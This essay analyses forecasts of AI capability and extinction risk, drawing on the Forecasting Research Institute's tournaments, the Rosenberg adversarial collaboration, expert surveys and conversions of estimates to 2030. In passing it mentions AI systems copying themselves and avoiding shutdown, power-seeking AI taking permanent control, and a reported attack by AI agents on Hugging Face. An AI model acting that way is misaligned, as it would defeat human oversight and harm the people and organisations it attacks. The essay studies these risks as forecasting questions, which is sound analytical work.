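### Does a good record on benchmarks carry over to catastrophe?

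The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions about the past few years, and found no significant relationship between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks. The experts had done better on AI, but superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all the questions. Neither group can therefore use its overall record to show that its estimate of extinction risk is better.

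Similarly, people in the AI Digest survey who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

This isn't very surprising, because a score on a mathematics test bears mainly on the first of the six steps in Carlsmith's argument, whether developers can build powerful enough systems. Someone could predict every score correctly and still be wrong about whether such systems would seek power or whether governments would stop them. The superforecasters' poor record on AI is a reason to expect capabilities sooner than they do, but a much weaker reason to multiply their estimate of the risk of extinction by ten.

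### What a failed warning tells us

No one would be alive to confirm a correct forecast of human extinction, so the tournament's organizers had to reward other things. For the same reason, the failure of every past prediction of the end of the world is poor evidence that the world has been safe. Anyone able to check would find that those predictions had failed, however great the danger had been. Smaller disasters and near misses are better evidence because people survive to count them.

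People might survive to see a permanent loss of control, but they would still have to agree that it had happened and that it was permanent.

False alarms give us a reason to trust a forecaster less. Suppose we think a forecaster is equally likely to be a good judge, whose confident predictions come true 80% of the time, or a poor one, whose predictions come true 10% of the time. After one miss, the chance that he is a good judge falls from 50% to about 18%, and the chance we should give his next confident prediction falls from 45% to 23%. But his mistake doesn't affect any other evidence for the event he is predicting.

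Musk's missed deadlines are of this kind, because he stated most of them with confidence. The same reasoning applies much less to people who give low probabilities. Christiano put the chance of irreversibly losing control of AI by September 2027 at 4%, so if the date passes without such a loss, that will barely count against him.

Some warnings are too vague to score because they don't include a numerical probability. Christiano has also said there is "a reasonable chance we're in a world where, in six months," a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls this timing an outlier even among people who worry about AI. If neither happens by the end of May 2027, his critics will probably call it a failed prediction, and he could reply that a reasonable chance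 is not a certainty.

Past forecasting errors matter because most people can't judge the technical arguments for themselves and have to decide whom to listen to. To do that, they need to know who has been wrong before, in which direction and by how much. Mowshowitz disagrees. He thinks past failures are unimportant and that only what happens next matters, and he is right that Simon's mistake in 1965 can't make AI safe in 2027.

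The tournament will soon provide a little more evidence. One of its questions is whether Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

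## Why do the estimates differ so much?

Much of the difference comes from people forecasting different events over different periods. The rest is mostly disagreement about what happens once powerful AI exists. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. But after two months of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

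The table groups the main estimates by event. Its LEAP figures for mass deaths come from a Bloomberg article that the Greek site Insider.gr republished in September 2026. They don't assume any particular speed of AI progress, and the experts' 0.3% matches the rough figure calculated from a 23% chance of rapid progress.

| Event | Source | Who answered | When | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
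| *AI reaches a capability* | | | | | |
| Human-level AI | Kurzweil | Inventor at Google | 1999, repeated in 2024 | 2029 | No probability |
| AI smarter than all humans combined | Musk | Head of SpaceX | August 2026 | 2030 or 2031 | No probability |
| Human-level AI | Legg | Co-founder of Google DeepMind | January 2025 | 2028 | 50% |
| Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody slows development | AI Futures Project | Its own forecasters | November 2026 | End of 2027 | Over 50% |
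| AGI | Survey of AI safety leaders | 59 people | February 2026 | None | Median 2033 |
| HLMI | AI Impacts | 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | None | 50% by 2042 |
| AGI, if it arrives by 2100 | LEAP, Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts | April–May 2026 | 2100 | Median 2050 |
| *Loss of control or disempowerment, with or without extinction* | | | | | |
| Irreversible loss of control | Christiano | OpenAI Foundation director | September 2026 | September 2029 | 15% |
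| Permanent disempowerment by power-seeking AI | Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy researcher | 2021; 2022 | 2070 | 5%; over 10% |
| Existential catastrophe | Survey of AI safety leaders | 59 people | February 2026 | 2100 | Median 25% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | AI Impacts | AI researchers | December 2024 | None | Median 10% |
| *AI kills at least 10% of humanity* | | | | | |
| Mass deaths | LEAP, in Insider.gr | AI experts | May–June 2026 | 2030 | Median 0.3% |
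| Mass deaths | LEAP, in Insider.gr | Superforecasters | May–June 2026 | 2030 | Median 0.1% |
| *Extinction or permanent collapse* | | | | | |
| Either outcome | Rosenberg and colleagues | 11 worried experts | May 2023 | 2100 | Median 20% |
| Either outcome | Rosenberg and colleagues | 11 sceptics | May 2023 | 2100 | Median 0.12% |
| *Extinction* | | | | | |
| Robots annihilate humanity | Musk | Head of SpaceX | March 2025 | 2030 to 2035 | 10% to 20% |
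| AI kills everyone | Hubinger | Anthropic safety researcher | September 2026 | 2036 | Over 10% |
| AI kills everyone | Hinton | Computer scientist | September 2026 | About 2036 | About 10% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2022 tournament | AI experts | June–October 2022 | 2030 | Median 0.02% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | June–October 2022 | 2030 | Median 0.0001% |

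### Converting a ten-year risk into a risk by 2030

Hubinger's and Hinton's estimates run to about 2036, so comparing them with forecasts for 2030 requires a conversion. The simplest assumption is that the risk is the same every year. A 10% risk over ten years means a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole decade. The chance of avoiding it in any single year is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 98.95%, so the yearly risk is about 1.05%.

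There are about 4.3 years between September 2026 and the end of 2030. The chance of no catastrophe in that time is 0.9 to the power of 0.43, or 95.6%, so the risk is 4.4%. In general, if the risk over T years is P, the risk over the first t years is 1 − (1 − P)^(t/T).

The answer changes a lot if some years are more dangerous than others. These figures all start from the same 10% over ten years.

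| How the yearly risk behaves | Risk by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Stays constant | 4.4% |
| Starts at zero and rises steadily | 1.9% |
| Doubles every year | 0.2% |

Hubinger worries mainly about superintelligence, so a risk that rises over time probably fits his view better than a constant one. But if he expects superintelligence by 2028, much of his 10% risk could come before the end of 2030, and 4.4% would be too low.

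Christiano's estimate instead has to be extended to reach 2030. He gives a 4% risk of losing control in the first year and 15% over three, which implies a yearly risk of about 5.9% in the second and third years. If that rate continued, the total risk by the end of 2030 would be about 21%. He hasn't given a figure for 2030, and he might expect the risk to fall after the first few years if people had learned to control the systems by then.

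Musk's answer to Ted Cruz in March 2025 is harder to convert, because "5 to 10 years" could refer to several different periods. The calculations below all treat his 10% to 20% as the chance that humanity is annihilated.

| What Musk may have meant | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| A constant yearly risk from March 2025 to March 2035 | 6% to 12% |
| No risk until March 2030, then a constant yearly risk until March 2035 | 1.7% to 3.5% |
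| The whole risk falls within five years, by March 2030 | At least 10% to 20% |
| Annihilation becomes possible between 2030 and 2035 | No figure follows |

Musk's short podcast answer can therefore be read as anything from about 2% to 20%. The lowest range fits his words best if he was giving the period in which the event itself would happen. None of these figures is Musk's own forecast for 2030.

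### How much the choice of event matters

Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. They also asked about a less extreme disaster before 2100, in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median estimate for this was 1%, about eight times their final estimate for an existential catastrophe. The worried group's median was 32%, only 1.6 times their final estimate for an existential catastrophe.

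The choice of event therefore explains some of the gap. Sceptics think it would be very hard to kill the last survivors, so they look less worried about AI than they are when asked about extinction. But the worried group's estimate for the less extreme disaster was still 32 times the sceptics' estimate.

The study's definition excludes a future in which AI permanently takes control but most people survive. One participant in the worried group lowered their estimate during the study because they had come to think that this kind of takeover was more likely and that extinction or collapse was less likely. A commenter on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, guessed that extinction might be one-fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. If the definition included permanent loss of control, the worried group's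 estimate would probably be well above 20%.

In forecasts of capabilities, too, the definition can matter more than who makes the forecast. In the AI Impacts survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the date by 56 years, more than the gap between Musk's date and almost any other in the table.

### How much the date of the question matters

LEAP's overall estimates make it possible to compare 2026 with the 2022 tournament, which used almost the same threshold for a catastrophe.

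| Chance that AI kills about 10% of humanity or more | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, although little more than half of the original forecast period remained. Their estimate for 2100 hardly changed, so they seem to expect some of the risk sooner without thinking the total risk is much higher. The gap between experts and superforecasters for 2030 shrank from 35-fold to threefold.

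The two panels had different kinds of experts, and the superforecasters may not be the same people, so the difference shouldn't be attributed entirely to four years of AI progress. Both LEAP groups also answered before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so these figures don't reflect any effect the attack had on their views.

News can also make people less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues ran their study in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously. One of the three went from 60% to 30%.

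### Two months of argument

The organizers chose participants who disagreed. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had explained their reasons well. The worried group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them. The gap between the groups therefore partly reflects how the organizers picked them, and it doesn't measure how far apart typical experts are.

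Participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarize each other's position and look for questions that might settle their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

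| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. When the organizers asked everyone for each side's three best arguments, the sceptics and the worried group gave much the same ones. Karger and colleagues had also found that views on both sides changed little in the larger tournament, despite four months of discussion and rewards for persuasive arguments.

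People rarely convert each other in studies of this kind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of researchers who had worked with an opponent to test rival theories said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Those researchers could usually run an experiment together, which nobody can do for human extinction.

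### What would change their minds

The participants and organizers proposed about 250 "cruxes", events whose outcome would change people's estimates, and turned the best into forecasting questions. Almost all of these questions will have an answer by 2030. The table shows a few of the medians.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (worried; sceptical) | Worried group's risk estimate if it does; if not | Sceptics' risk estimate if it does; if not |
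|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown | 25%; 1% | 25%; 23% | 1%; 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views on the risk | 20%; 3% | 6%; 32% | 0.1%; 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their views on the risk | 30%; 5% | 28%; 17% | 1%; 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5%; 2% | 40%; 19% | 0.2%; 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10%; 20% | 20%; 24% | 0.12%; 0.1% |

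Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row aren't always consistent with each other the way one person's would be. The organizers also calculated the "if not" estimates from participants' other answers.

The METR question was among the most useful for narrowing the disagreement between the two sides. For a typical pair, learning the answer would reduce the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Sceptics would become ten times as worried if METR found such abilities, but they thought there was only a 1% chance of this.

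The sceptics could not have expected the answer to any single question to change their estimates much more. Someone who gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe can't also see a 20% chance that new evidence will raise their estimate to 1%, because their estimate today would then have to be at least 0.2%. A sceptic can still be badly surprised, and several surprises together might change their estimate much more than one would, but the study didn't include questions about combinations.

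The two groups mostly expected different developments to change their minds. The worried group would respond to progress in making AI systems safe, and the sceptics to new weapons able to cause extinction or to AI systems actually seeking power. Faster economic growth or compulsory testing of models would not have changed the estimate of the typical member of either group. A mathematical breakthrough would not have changed their estimates much either, so even people who accept that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis may still disagree about extinction as much as before. The Hugging Face attack is closer to what the sceptics said would persuade them, because it was a real event and not a theoretical argument, but breaking into a company's systems is still far from escaping shutdown.

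### Different starting points

In the study, "powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics gave it a 90% chance of existing by 2100, slightly more than the worried group's 88%. The groups disagreed far more about what would follow. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do this, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

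The two sides nearly agree about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI will cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad in that time, and the worried group gave 40%. Those outcomes are broader than existential catastrophe, and no one has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead. Still, the similar estimates suggest that much of the dispute is about how soon AI might do terrible harm, which is also the question for anyone asking about 2030.

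The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents and many of the large mammals there died out. Both are historical comparisons, and the two groups disagree about which one resembles the arrival of superhuman AI. Past technologies never acted on their own, as superhuman AI might, but people design AI and can test it first, which the mammals could not do with humans.

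Each side also thought the other's outcome depended on too many things happening. Sceptics listed the many steps between today's AI and extinction and multiplied their probabilities, much as Carlsmith did. A worried participant replied that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that survival also requires many things, such as solving alignment and getting rival developers to cooperate. A forecaster can get a low or a high estimate of the risk from the same facts by choosing which outcome to break into steps. The worried group also trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did.

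*Why They Disagree* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from public debate. It used an automated method to map leading optimists' and pessimists' arguments on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that they disagree mainly about causes and predictions, and much less about values. One podcast's guests are a narrow sample, but the finding makes it less likely that the dispute comes from different views on how much human survival matters.

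Across all of LEAP's questions, Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Even if the experts agreed completely, their forecasts would still cover a wide range of outcomes.

### Incentives and selection

Commercial incentives might explain why the leaders of AI companies expect so much more from AI than LEAP's panel does. But leaders may also know about unreleased systems, or have founded AI companies because they already believed AI would change everything. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations, so we can't use it to estimate by how many years, if any, commercial incentives shorten a forecast.

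People with an incentive to predict early AGI don't necessarily have one to predict catastrophe, since a warning can also lead to regulation. People who dismiss the danger, such as Huang, can have money at stake too.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that experts' estimates range from practically zero, for LeCun, to 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Its survey found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe, which it treats mainly as a gap in knowledge. But selection could also explain the pattern, because people who find the arguments for danger unconvincing have little reason to spend years studying them.

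The AI Impacts data suggest that the effect is modest among ordinary AI researchers, because those who had thought little about the subject gave much the same risk as the rest. Grace also checked whether the organizers' reputation attracted worried people. In 2022 she sent invitations with different affiliations and logos, some from institutes known for their concern about AI, and saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she doesn't claim it was a careful experiment. She did find one bias in who responded. Women answered about two-thirds as often as the average and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers she contacted.

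Selection probably matters much more when organizers choose people for their involvement in AI safety. The 59 safety leaders gave a median risk of 25% by 2100, two and a half times the AI researchers' 10%, which had no deadline. That ratio roughly indicates the combined effect of selection and expertise, but it doesn't show which matters more.

People also learn from their peers. For both groups in the 2023 study, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a change of mind among people you trust suggests important new evidence, though deference could have the same effect. Either way, 11 estimates from people who read and trust each other provide less information than 11 independent ones, and this applies equally to the superforecasters and the safety researchers.
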